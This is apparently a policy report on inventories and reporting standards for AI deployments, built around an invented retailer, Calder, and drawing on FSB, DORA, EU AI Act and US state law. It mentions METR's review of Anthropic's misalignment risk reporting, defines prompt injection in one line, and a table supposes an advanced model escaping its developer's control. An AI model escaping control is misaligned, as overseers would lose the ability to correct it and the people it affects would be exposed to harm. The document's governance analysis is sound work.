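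The value of such a review depends on its terms. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. For the November work, METR also saw extensive internal data. Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

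In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern when the risk being assessed is that AI progress moves too fast. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR also cautions that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

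### What centralising costs

A central team is further from the work. The employee who saw $150 paid on a $1.50 complaint knew at once that something was wrong, while a risk officer looking at daily totals might have attributed the extra $7,425 to a busy morning.

A central team's delays can do more harm than its distance from the deployments. If each of Calder's 40 deployments changes once a month and the team can review only 25 changes a month, the backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 90 after six months. Long before then, some owners would start making changes without asking, and the central records would no longer describe what was running. The team could keep up if it reviewed only changes to payments, permissions and shared components, perhaps ten a month, and left the rest to the owners.

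Centralising can also remove a second check. If two teams look for the same fault and each misses it 20% of the time, both miss it in only 4% of cases, provided their mistakes are independent. Replacing them with one better team that misses 10% would then make Calder less safe. If their mistakes are correlated, the formula for two models' joint errors shows that the chance of both teams missing the fault reaches 10% at a correlation of 0.375. Two teams that rely on the same supplier's documents could easily exceed that correlation, which would make the single team the better choice. Calder would lose less than this example implies, because its functions mostly check for different things and few faults get a second look.

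A wrong central rule does more damage than a missed fault because everyone applies it, as happened with UBS's rule on AAA-rated CDOs. If Calder's central team classed all read-only agents as low-risk, every department would stop looking closely at them at the same time.

Centralising records brings most of the gains with few of these drawbacks, which come mainly from centralising decisions. To find the 24 deployments, the shared payment tool or the shortage of spare employees, somebody needs access to matching records from every function, but does not need to approve each change. Similarly, the Basel Committee let banks keep several databases if they could reconcile them. The federated model therefore looks best for a company like Calder, with one named person who is responsible for the total risk, reports directly to the board and can stop deployments that share a fault. Central approval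 before release is easier to justify for a developer whose models could cause irreversible harm, because a delay of weeks matters little by comparison.

### Why staff would report bad news

All these arrangements rely on people further down to report problems, and those people often have good reasons not to. For example, the manager who runs the refund agent might discover that it sometimes pays the same customer twice. If she reports this, the risk team will suspend the agent for three weeks, and her department will pay $60,000 in overtime. She thinks that if she keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out and the department will lose $200,000, including penalties. The expected cost of silence is $20,000, so her department does better if she doesn't report the problem.

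Calder could change her answer in two ways. It could make reporting cheaper, for example by spending $10,000 to lower the agent's payment cap and check large refunds by hand instead of suspending the agent. Or it could make discovery more likely, for example by having internal auditors test a few deployments each month without warning. At a 40% chance of discovery, silence would cost an expected $80,000, more than the full suspension. Making reporting cheaper is probably the better place to start, because heavier policing also teaches people to put less in writing.

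The FSB recommends a culture that encourages early escalation and learning from near misses, but this will do little if a manager's bonus depends on costs that a report would raise. People also fail to report problems they do not recognise, as at UBS, where staff apparently believed the positions were safe. METR doubted some of the survey evidence in Anthropic's February report for a related reason, since its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

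Anthropic's disclosures are a mildly encouraging example. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentator who had at first been sceptical of the reports welcomed the August one because it revealed alarming things the company did not have to disclose, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The private version suggests that doubts about the speed-up reached the people who wrote the company's assessment, and were weakened only afterwards, in what the public was told.

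A board's reaction to the first complete count affects whether owners report deployments in the future. When Calder completes its inventory, the count will rise from 32 to 40 because it will include eight deployments that were already running but not listed. If the directors treat the increase as a failure by the eight owners who came forward, other owners will hesitate to report theirs.

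## What regulators can see across organisations

Once Calder has a complete inventory, its board can see that 24 of its 40 deployments depend on one hosted language model. A regulator with a copy of the inventory would learn this only about Calder. To count the banks, insurers and other retailers that depend on the same model, the regulator has to combine their reports, which it can do only if the reports all identify the model or its supplier in the same way.

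### Three complete reports

Suppose Calder, the bank Marlow and an invented insurer called Orrin each send a regulator an accurate report. Each organisation states how many AI deployments it has and how many of them depend on its most used model, but does not name that model.

| Firm | AI deployments | Deployments on its main model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Orrin | 30 | 10 | 33% |
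| Calder | 40 | 24 | 60% |

These figures would look the same whether the firms used three different models or all used one. But if each model has a 1% chance of failing in a given quarter, independently of the others, the chance that all three firms lose their main model in the same quarter is one in a million with three models and 1% with one. More careful counting inside each firm would not help the regulator tell these cases apart.

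Suppose all three firms do use the same model, from an invented developer called Halden. Marlow buys from Halden directly, and Orrin buys through a cloud company. Calder buys directly for 9 of its deployments and gets the other 15 inside software from other suppliers. If each firm names only the company it pays, the regulator will find just 24 of the 49 deployments that depend on Halden.

The firms' emergency plans may also conflict. Suppose each plans to switch to the same second developer if Halden fails, and that developer has room for 25 more deployments. Each firm's plan would work if it switched alone, but together they need room for 49. Calder's deployment owners made the same mistake with their spare employees, but a colleague with access to all their plans could have noticed it, whereas nobody inside any of the three firms can notice this conflict.

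### What financial authorities collect

Financial authorities have only begun to gather this kind of information. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The results appear in its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

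A large majority of the authorities collect data on how financial firms use AI, usually through surveys. Most of these exercises are voluntary and irregular. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none more often. A voluntary survey may miss the firms that matter most, since a bank with poor records has good reason not to reply.

The authorities also define AI differently. Some use definitions from the OECD or the EU's AI Act, some have their own, and a few have none. Firms also classify models inconsistently. If two banks buy the same model and modify it, one may call the result a third-party model and the other may call it internally developed. Two banks with identical systems could therefore file opposite reports, one saying that 100% of its AI comes from outside and the other saying 0%.

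The most informative survey the FSB describes is the one by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, partly because they ask firms to name their main suppliers. In 2024 the top three providers of AI models accounted for 44% of all mentions of model providers, up from 18% in 2022. Third parties had implemented 33% of AI uses, compared with 17% two years earlier. A regulator could not have calculated the 44% from reports like the three in the table above. But the figure is based on mentions, so a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings may count as much as one that uses it to screen payments. Firms rated only about 16% of their third-party uses as highly material.

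Authorities know least about whether AI makes firms behave alike, for example by selling the same shares at the same moment, and few collect data on this. The FSB says that direct measures, such as stress tests of how AI models interact, do not yet exist, and that there is little empirical evidence of an effect on markets.

Outages can provide indirect evidence that many investors rely on the same AI service. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volumes, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors relied on ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data, but it does not show that ChatGPT had been leading them to make the same trades.

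The FSB's survey is more than a year and a half old, and many authorities planned to collect more data, but the difficulty remains. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. It also reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions.

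### Measuring dependence on a supplier

The FSB proposes measures that authorities could use to judge whether dependence on an AI supplier threatens the financial system.

| What the regulator wants to know | Measures the FSB proposes | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: would losing the service stop something essential? | Registers of critical AI services; the number of critical applications from third parties; AI services named in firms' recovery plans | Firms usually judge for themselves what is critical |
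| Concentration: how many firms and services depend on one supplier? | The number of critical services that one supplier, or several closely connected ones, supports; suppliers' market shares | The regulator has to know who owns each supplier and who supplies it |
| Substitutability: could firms switch? | Rivals' prices and performance; the cost and time of switching; the number of competitors | A rival with room for one firm may not have room for all |
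| Systemic importance: how much of the financial system would suffer? | The number of systemically important firms that use outside AI for critical operations; their share of the sector's assets | A firm's size does not show how much work its AI does |

The danger comes from a service that is critical, widely used and hard to replace, so a high figure in only one row need not be alarming. If nine banks in ten used the same spelling assistant, the market would be very concentrated, but banks could carry on without it. A fraud-screening service that only one small bank used might be critical to that bank and hard to replace, yet its failure would barely affect anyone else.

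Authorities have made uneven progress on these measures. Many ask about third-party AI, but only a few try to assess how critical it is, and the FSB found little evidence that any were examining substitutability in depth. Firms' own ratings could also mislead. Each of 200 banks might honestly rate a service as non-critical because it is only a minor convenience to them, but if the service failed, all 200 would be looking for extra staff on the same day.

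A regulator also has to look at the companies a supplier depends on. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: computer chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and the applications people use. Chips are the most concentrated layer. Calder's refund agent is an application that relies on the other four layers, but Calder has a contract only with the company that sold it the software. Two banks that have deliberately chosen different models could still depend on the same cloud company or chip maker.

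Large technology companies increasingly operate in several layers and sell them together. This can be cheaper and work better for customers, but it makes leaving harder. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence because a bank with its own copy can keep using it if the developer fails.

Open-weight models are harder for a regulator to track. The FSB points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract, so a regulator who counted contracts would miss them. A flaw in a popular open-weight model could affect hundreds of firms whose supplier records don't list the model.

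### The EU's register of technology suppliers

The EU's register of technology suppliers is the closest thing to a working system for joining firms' reports. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to keep a "register of information" about their contracts for technology services and submit it to their national supervisors. The supervisors pass the registers to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets.

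For each contract, a firm records the supplier, the type of service, the business function it supports and whether that function is critical or important. If it is, the firm must also record how easily it could replace the supplier and which important subcontractors the supplier uses. These entries correspond roughly to the FSB's questions about criticality and substitutability, and the authorities can combine firms' registers to work out concentration.

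To combine firms' registers, the authorities need a common code for each supplier. WatersTechnology's *DORA stalls over identifier dispute* describes how the securities authority (ESMA) and the European Commission disagreed for several months over which of two identifiers to use, leaving firms unable to complete their registers. The final rules accept either code for EU suppliers, so the authorities may have to match the two before they can count suppliers across registers.

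The data also needed a lot of cleaning. According to the three authorities' summary of a voluntary rehearsal in 2024, only 6.5% of nearly 1,000 registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The EBA found more problems when national supervisors tested their submissions the following spring. Its *Observations from testing of RoI reporting to the ESAs* (2025) reports that supervisors often had to go back to firms and submit the data again.

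The registers were still good enough for the European authorities to use in deciding which suppliers were critical to the financial system. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they collected the registers, then worked with national supervisors to assess each supplier's systemic importance, the functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that appeared critical could object before the final decision.

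In November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies, which ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) gives in alphabetical order. By type, they are:

- cloud and software companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP;
- telecoms and data-centre companies: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange;
- consultancies and outsourcing companies: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services;
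- financial data and software companies: Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk.

Most of these names are unsurprising, so the list is modest evidence of what combined data can reveal. A harder test would be whether regulators can use the registers to find a small supplier that many banks depend on without realising it.

The list contains no specialist AI developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme.

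Designation lets the authorities inspect a supplier, request information from it, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. Several designated suppliers are European subsidiaries, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over the cloud companies could still be limited.

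For AI, the register's main weakness is that firms list contracts, not models. If Marlow and Orrin were in the EU, Marlow's register would name Halden. Orrin's would name the cloud company, and Halden only if it were an important subcontractor behind a critical function. Calder would have no register unless its store-card business counted as a financial company. Authorities also receive the registers only once a year, while a firm can change models in an afternoon. The register is therefore more useful for finding long-standing dependence on large suppliers than for showing who uses a particular model today.

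DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents, so regulators can see what happens when suppliers fail. The first joint report on these incidents, published in June 2026, covers 2025. Third parties caused about a third of the failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). But the law firm Pillsbury notes that reporting practices were inconsistent across the EU, so a high count in one country may only mean that its firms report more incidents.

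### What general AI laws collect

DORA covers technology of all kinds, but only in finance. Laws written for AI apply across industries, and most of their reporting duties fall on the companies that develop AI.

| Law | Who has to report | What authorities receive | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Providers of the systems; public bodies that use them | An entry in an EU database; from providers, reports of serious incidents | From December 2027 |
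| EU AI Act: the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Notice that a model has reached the threshold; reports of serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; from the largest developers, summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally | Since January 2026 |
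| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Registration; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Similar information, with annual independent audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). European banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). From August 2026, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot, but this doesn't give regulators a list of chatbots.

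The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California, Illinois and New York all require developers to publish safety frameworks, and that New York's reporting duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The three states' laws deal with catastrophes. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

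The gaps between the laws are easiest to see by asking who would have to report some of the failures described so far.

| What happens | Who has to tell an authority |
|---|---|
| The hosted language model stops working for a day | Financial firms in the EU, if the outage counts as a major incident for them |
| Three Calder agents read cents as dollars and overpay customers | Nobody |
| A supplier's recruitment software unfairly rejects women | The supplier, for use in the EU from December 2027 |
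| Thieves copy customer records from a refund system | The company that holds the records, under privacy laws in many places |
| An advanced model escapes its developer's control and somebody is injured | The developer, under SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable models |

The largest gap in what regulators can see concerns ordinary deployers. Calder does not develop advanced models, is not a public body and is mostly not a financial firm, so it has to tell regulators very little about its AI. The EU database will not fill this gap even when it is running, because private companies, unlike public bodies, generally do not have to register their use of high-risk systems. The database will list the recruitment software once, under its supplier's name, however many companies use it.

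Thresholds for reporting serious incidents create another gap, because many small losses can add up to a large one. Each of Calder's three faulty agents overpaid by $7,425 a day, which no regulator would consider serious. If the supplier had sent the same faulty tool to 10,000 retailers, and one agent at each had used it, they would lose about $74 million a day between them. No retailer's loss would be large enough to report, so a regulator who relied on reports of serious incidents might never learn of the combined loss.

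Regulators could try to close these gaps by asking the few companies that sell the most widely used models how many customers they have in each industry. This would cost less than making every retailer file a register like a bank's, and Halden's answer would reveal more about concentration than thousands of retailers' forms. But Halden may not know who uses its model through a cloud company, or which customers could not manage without it, so regulators would still need reports from deployers in industries where an outage could endanger people or essential services.

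### Regulators with separate lists

Regulators also divide the oversight of AI among themselves, much as Calder's oversight functions do. A financial regulator may oversee Calder's store card, a privacy authority its customer records, a consumer agency its refunds, an employment agency its hiring and a safety inspectorate its forklifts. All five could keep accurate files on Calder and still not know that several of the systems use the same model.

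General AI laws can add to this division. Under the EU's AI Act, financial supervisors will normally enforce the rules for high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, while other authorities oversee most other uses. A policymaker warned that the European Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on model risk (Clancy, 2024, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*).

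In the United States, developers report safety incidents to an emergency-services office in California and to an office within the financial regulator in New York. The two agencies could therefore receive reports of the same incident at different times and in different words. Anyone adding up the reports might count it twice, just as Calder's teams recorded one possible theft as three risks.

The FSB encourages regulators of different financial sectors to share their data, and suggests that they also learn from bodies such as competition authorities, which study suppliers' market shares. In January 2026 the three EU authorities signed an agreement with their British counterparts on overseeing critical technology suppliers, according to Business Quarter. Agreements like this let regulators exchange information, but regulators can combine their data only if their records match.

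### The case against joining the data

Firms have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A bank's supplier list can reveal its plans and weak points, and the FSB found that firms may hesitate to give details in public settings. This is a stronger objection to a public database than to a confidential one. Financial supervisors already hold far more sensitive information about banks, and the EU authorities published the names of the 19 critical suppliers without saying which banks use them. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public-records law. But sharing data among regulators weakens this protection because each extra copy could leak.

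Theft is a more serious concern, because an attacker could use joined data to find where one attack would do the most damage. In the simulation by Leytes, attacks on critical vendors caused far larger losses than attacks on minor ones, so a list showing which vendors are critical would be valuable to criminals. The largest suppliers are already well known, but the links between particular firms and suppliers are sensitive, as are firms' own judgments about which suppliers they could not replace. Replacing suppliers' names with scrambled codes would give little protection if the scrambling method leaked too, because an attacker could scramble the name of every known supplier and look for matches.

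Regulators can reduce the damage from a theft of their data by collecting less of it. To find where many firms rely on the same supplier, they need to know which suppliers each firm uses and for what kind of function. They do not need system designs, access permissions or security settings.

Regulators could also avoid keeping a permanent record of firms' dependencies by asking about one supplier at a time. A regulator might name Halden's model and give 50 firms two days to say which of their critical functions depend on it. Anyone who later broke into the regulator's systems would find much less. But this works only if the firms keep good inventories and the regulator knows which model to ask about.

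Regulators may collect the data and then do little with it. The FSB's members reported high costs and shortages of staff and skills, and a regulator that cannot check the registers it already has will learn little from collecting more. Better software may help. Leytes trained a system to predict which AI vendors would cause problems that spread among banks if attackers compromised them. Given one vendor that would and one that would not, the system ranked the first as riskier about 82% of the time. It relied partly on a map of nearly 2,500 links between vendors and banks, which is the kind of data regulators would have to collect. But the vendors, banks and links were all invented, so the result does not show how well the method would work on real ones.

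The EU's experience is more encouraging, since its authorities published a list of 19 critical suppliers about ten months after DORA began to apply, despite the faults in the data. It is too early to know whether overseeing them will prevent any failures. A regulator can't create a second supplier where none exists, and Business Quarter notes that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers even when the authorities oversee them directly.

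Even so, a regulator that knew about the 49 deployments could have Marlow, Orrin and Calder rehearse their switch to the backup developer on the same day, which none of the three firms could arrange alone. They would then discover the shortage before Halden failed.

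## What a reporting standard would need to contain

Marlow, Orrin and Calder could rehearse the loss of Halden's model on the same day only if each could find the deployments that depend on it. They would also have to identify the model in the same way for the regulator to match their records. A reporting standard would specify in advance which facts each organisation records about its AI and in what form.

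Since 2008, financial authorities have tried several times to create common records. Three of these attempts help show which details a standard for AI should specify from the start.

### A code for every company

When Lehman Brothers failed, it consisted of nearly 3,000 legal entities, which its trading partners had recorded under various names and in-house codes. Two databases might list the same Lehman company under different abbreviations, and two entries reading "Lehman Brothers" might refer to separate companies with separate debts. The industry had no shared code that would let a computer match the records.

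The legal-entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity anywhere in the world, fills that gap. A public database lists each entity's official name and address under its code. A formula produces the last two characters from the other 18, so software can catch most typing errors.

The first codes appeared in 2012, nearly four years after Lehman's failure. The database began to collect the names of parent companies only in 2017, although a bank needs them to add up what it could lose to a whole group. Many companies saw little reason to get a code until regulators insisted. The number of codes roughly doubled in 2017, as firms prepared for an EU rule that would stop investment firms from trading for clients who lacked a required code. Companies have to renew their codes every year, and many let them lapse.

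An LEI can identify Halden but not its models, and no code with similar reach exists for AI models. Brand names are a poor substitute because a developer may let customers request "the latest version", a label that points to a different model after each update. Calder should therefore record the exact version and the date it was in use. For an open-weight model, it could also record a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Only Halden can supply an equivalent for a model that never leaves its servers.

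### Ten years to repair swap data

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. In 2010 Congress required firms to report their swaps, because regulators could not see risks building up in that market before the crisis. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wrote most of the rules, and firms began sending data to privately run databases at the end of 2012.

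The rules listed what firms had to report but left much of the format to the firms and the databases. Suppose three firms report swaps with an interest rate of 2.5%. One enters 2.5, another enters 0.025, and the third enters 250 because it counts in hundredths of a percentage point. All three reports are accurate, but averaging the entries would give a rate of about 84%.

In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data reported to it. The Whale was a JPMorgan trader whose positions had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before, the kind of positions the reports should have revealed.

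International committees of regulators published common codes and definitions in 2017 and 2018. The CFTC adopted many of them in 2020, and firms had to comply from December 2022, almost ten years after reporting began. A common code for types of swap followed in January 2024. Firms that had already built a reporting system had to rebuild it, so the loose early rules probably saved them little money.

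Calder could easily make the same mistake. If it asked its owners to report each deployment's "autonomy", one might write "high", another "human in the loop" and a third "3".

### Common forms for incidents

A bank that suffers one cyberattack may have to describe it to several authorities on different forms. The Financial Stability Board documented this problem in 2021 and in April 2025 published a common format, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks, and has standard fields for what happened, its effects and how the firm resolved it. Each authority decides how much of the format to adopt and keeps its own reporting deadlines and thresholds.

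The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved, and only a few are mandatory.

FIRE took about three and a half years to produce, and it is too early to tell what either format can fix. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, has suggested FIRE as a possible model for reporting AI incidents. The association also wants a clearer list of the ways AI can fail, and guidance on how each fits existing duties to report cyber incidents. Its examples include model drift, when a model gets worse as conditions change, and prompt injection, when an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads.

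An incident report would be much more useful for aggregation if it also named the deployment, the model version and any shared tool. If thousands of retailers reported small overpayments and all gave the same code for the payment tool, a regulator could add up the losses and trace them to one supplier.

### Eleven elements

The table sets out a standard for AI deployments. "Existing" means an official rule or standard already asks some organisations for the information. "Proposed" means a published proposal or voluntary guidance recommends it for AI. "Inferred" means the case for reporting it is based on what went wrong at banks.

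| Element | What Calder would record | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and identifier | One entry per deployment, with a permanent number | Three teams file the refund agent under three names | Proposed; the permanent number is inferred |
| Model and version | The exact version, and the dates of its use | Nobody knows that 24 deployments share a model | Proposed |
| Vendor | The seller, and the host and developer behind it | A search for Halden finds only the 9 deployments that buy from it directly | Existing for EU financial firms, but only for some subcontractors |
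| Permissions and autonomy | What the system may and may not do, and when it must ask a person | An agent keeps access that it should never have had | Proposed |
| People affected | Who they are, how many, and whether Calder can undo the effect | A spelling assistant and a credit model each count as one | Proposed |
| Severity by type of harm | A separate estimate for each harm, in its own unit | Low financial losses obscure unfair rejections | Proposed |
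| Owner | A named person who can switch the system off | A supplier adds a feature and nobody answers for it | Proposed |
| Date and lineage | When each fact was true, and where it came from | A supplier's promise passes for a test result | Existing for banks' risk data; proposed for AI agents |
| Known gaps | "Unknown", never a blank or a zero | A missing estimate lowers the total | Existing for banks' risk data; inferred for AI |
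| Triggers for an update | The changes that make the entry invalid | Old tests vouch for a new model | Proposed |
| Deadline for an unplanned question | A first answer within 24 hours, and a checked one within five working days | The total arrives after the decision, as it did in 2008 | Inferred |

Most of the proposals come from the Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues designed for financial firms. Applying them to all 40 of Calder's deployments, rather than only to agents, is also an inference, but a small one, because a credit model, like an agent, has a version, an owner and a vendor.

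For permissions, voluntary guidance now supports recording when an agent must stop for human approval. In its final practices of October 2026, the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for such approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The refund agent's entry might list as triggers a refund above $200 and a third refund to the same customer within a month.

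A reporting standard would need to record how a system affects people as well as how many it affects. A system that writes to 10,000 customers about opening hours may matter less than one that decides 50 loan applications. Hsu and colleagues would record an agent's level of autonomy alongside other facts, including how sensitive its data is, whether anyone can easily reverse its actions, how it could affect customers and markets, and which groups of people it reaches.

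A standard can start recording lineage by labeling where each important fact in a Profile came from. Hsu and colleagues would mark each one as measured, taken from the system's settings, taken from a document, stated by the owner, or absent. Calder identified the model behind 9 of its 24 deployments from its own settings and relied on what suppliers had written for the other 15. The entries for those 15 deserve more doubt because a supplier may have changed models since.

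The 24-hour deadline is the least certain element. BCBS 239 gives no number of hours, and a shorter deadline would suit a company whose AI controls dangerous machinery. The standard still needs a number, because without one a company can always say it is working on the answer.

### One page for Calder's board

Calder's report to its board might look like this, with the entries behind each line available to any director who asks.

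| Line | Position on 30 November | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI deployments | 40, up from 32; the 8 additions were already running | Inventory, checked against payments to suppliers |
| Incomplete entries | 6: four lack a model and two lack an owner | Inventory |
| Largest shared dependency | Halden's model, with 24 deployments confirmed and 4 possible | Settings for 9, suppliers' documents for 15 |
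| Cover if that model fails | Spare employees for 10 of the 24 | Owners' plans added together; not tested |
| Over the limit | Discrimination: a gap of 6 percentage points in store-card approvals, against a limit of 3 | Measured on last quarter's applications |
| Within the limit | Financial loss, privacy and misuse | Owners' estimates; internal audit has checked a third |
| No estimate | Injuries from warehouse forklifts; employees' use of personal chatbots | None |
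| Decisions for the board | Whether to suspend the store-card model; whether to pay for a backup to Halden | Options paper attached |
| Responsible for this page | A named executive | Signed on 3 December |

The report has no overall score because the harms do not share a scale. The third line gives a range because four entries are incomplete. If all four used Halden's model, 28 deployments would depend on it.

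The third column takes space that Calder could have used for more risks, but the board can use it to judge how much to trust each line. The discrimination figure is based on real applications and justifies action now. The figure for cover is based on plans nobody has tried, so a director might reasonably ask for a test before spending money on a backup.

### What stops if the model goes tonight

A director asks at five o'clock on a Thursday which deployments depend on Halden's model and what would stop if Halden withdrew it that night. Calder has until five on Friday to answer.

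Staff can search the inventory for the model and find 24 deployments within minutes. They then call the suppliers of the four products with no model on record. Three reply that they use another developer's model, and the fourth does not answer in time. The first half of the answer is 24 confirmed deployments and one unknown.

This search can miss indirect dependence. An agent that orders stock might run on a different model but wait for the refund agent to report which goods are coming back. On Friday morning it would keep running but have nothing to act on. A Profile's record of which agents can give work to other agents would reveal some of these links. Calder could also list which other deployments' output each deployment needs.

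Calder can't answer the second half of the question from the standard's eleven elements, because none of them records how long each deployment's work can wait or what happens in the meantime. The standard therefore needs a twelfth element, the fallback. Suppose the 24 owners report that 8 deployments, such as the one that drafts job advertisements, could stop for a week without much harm. The work of the other 16 has to continue on Friday, and spare employees can cover only 10 of them. Calder can then decide that evening which 6 to leave uncovered so as to do the least damage.

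A withdrawal also differs from an outage because the model may never return. Employees who can do a deployment's work by hand for a day may be exhausted after two weeks. Calder would have to move all 24 deployments to another model and retest each one, and a team that could test four a week would need six weeks. A useful fallback entry would therefore state how long the arrangement can last.

### Template or principles

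Regulators could make the twelve elements a compulsory template, or set aims and let each organisation decide how to meet them. The FSB chose the second approach in its June 2026 draft, which it described as a menu of practices that firms could adapt to their size and risks.

GFMA supported the draft in its response of 21 July but worried that supervisors would treat examples as requirements. It asked the FSB to present dedicated inventory software and detailed documentation only as examples, and to let firms decide the scope and detail of their inventories. It argued that internal productivity tools should need less paperwork than systems that affect customers, and that business units could test some low-risk tools without involving the second line. It warned that rigid expectations tied to a particular technology "would quickly become obsolete".

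GFMA's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would pay the cost of complying with a strict template. But the changes to the FSB's own text show how quickly ideas about AI can become outdated. The June draft suggested that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". GFMA objected, and the final version four months later dropped the phrase. It instead told firms that agents "do not reason like humans", The Express Tribune reports. If the FSB had issued a compulsory form in June asking for each agent's job grade, the form would have been out of date within four months.

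The swap data is the best evidence for prescribing a common format. Firms that chose their own formats produced accurate reports that nobody could add up, and regulators needed a decade to repair them. Broad principles also let firms assess themselves generously, and some banks read BCBS 239 narrowly and declared themselves compliant.

GFMA's letter also supports part of this case. GFMA complains that its members already face conflicting definitions of basic terms in different places. It asks the FSB to distinguish an AI "system" from a "feature" inside a larger product and from a "use case", and to clarify whether "concentration risk" refers to providers, models or infrastructure. A firm cannot settle these definitions alone, because they are useful only if other firms use the same ones.

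The standard should therefore prescribe a common form for the few facts that have to match across organisations, such as identifiers, model versions, vendors and dates, and a common way to mark a fact as unknown. Each organisation should decide for itself how to estimate severity, which software to use and who reviews what. Permissions are harder to classify, because a common list of actions, such as reading data or moving money, would let a regulator compare firms, but somebody would have to revise it as agents became able to do new things.

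A template that applied only to companies that use AI would still leave many fields empty. GFMA points out that suppliers know far more about their models than their customers do, and that even financial institutions may lack the bargaining power to demand the information. Calder has less bargaining power than a global bank. GFMA wants the FSB to encourage suppliers to disclose important model changes promptly, but a standard would probably have to require this disclosure to support the version field and the update triggers. With one notice from Halden, thousands of customers could update their records without each sending an enquiry that might get no reply.

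### Cost, gaming and stale records

The most common complaint about such records is that they take too much work. Suppose a full entry takes 8 hours to compile and 2 hours a month to maintain, or 32 hours in the first year. Calder would spend 1,280 hours on its 40 deployments. If it kept full entries only for the 12 that pay out money, make decisions about people or could injure someone, it would spend 384 hours on them. Short entries for the other 28, with the identifier, model, vendor, owner and date, might take 4 hours each in the year, or 112 in all. The total would fall to 496 hours.

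Proportionate tiers like these should reduce the detail of an entry but never remove the entry. Each of the 28 minor deployments may deserve little attention alone, but Calder needs the model field filled in for all of them to see how many would fail together. Short forms may also get better answers. Authorities in the FSB's 2025 survey on monitoring AI recommended asking firms a few high-value questions, and one authority said its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because it was simple.

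Tiers give owners a reason to split up agents to avoid full reporting. If Calder required a full entry for any agent that could pay out more than $50,000 a day, the owner of the refund agent, which can pay out $200,000, could split it into five agents that each pay out up to $40,000. Calder could prevent this by counting agents as one when they share an owner, a purpose and a payment tool.

Random checks would catch some of the rest. If 6 of the 28 short entries should have been full ones, an auditor who examined 7 at random would have an 86% chance of finding at least one of the six. The chance would fall to 25% if only one entry were wrong, so sampling is better at revealing a widespread habit than a single dishonest owner.

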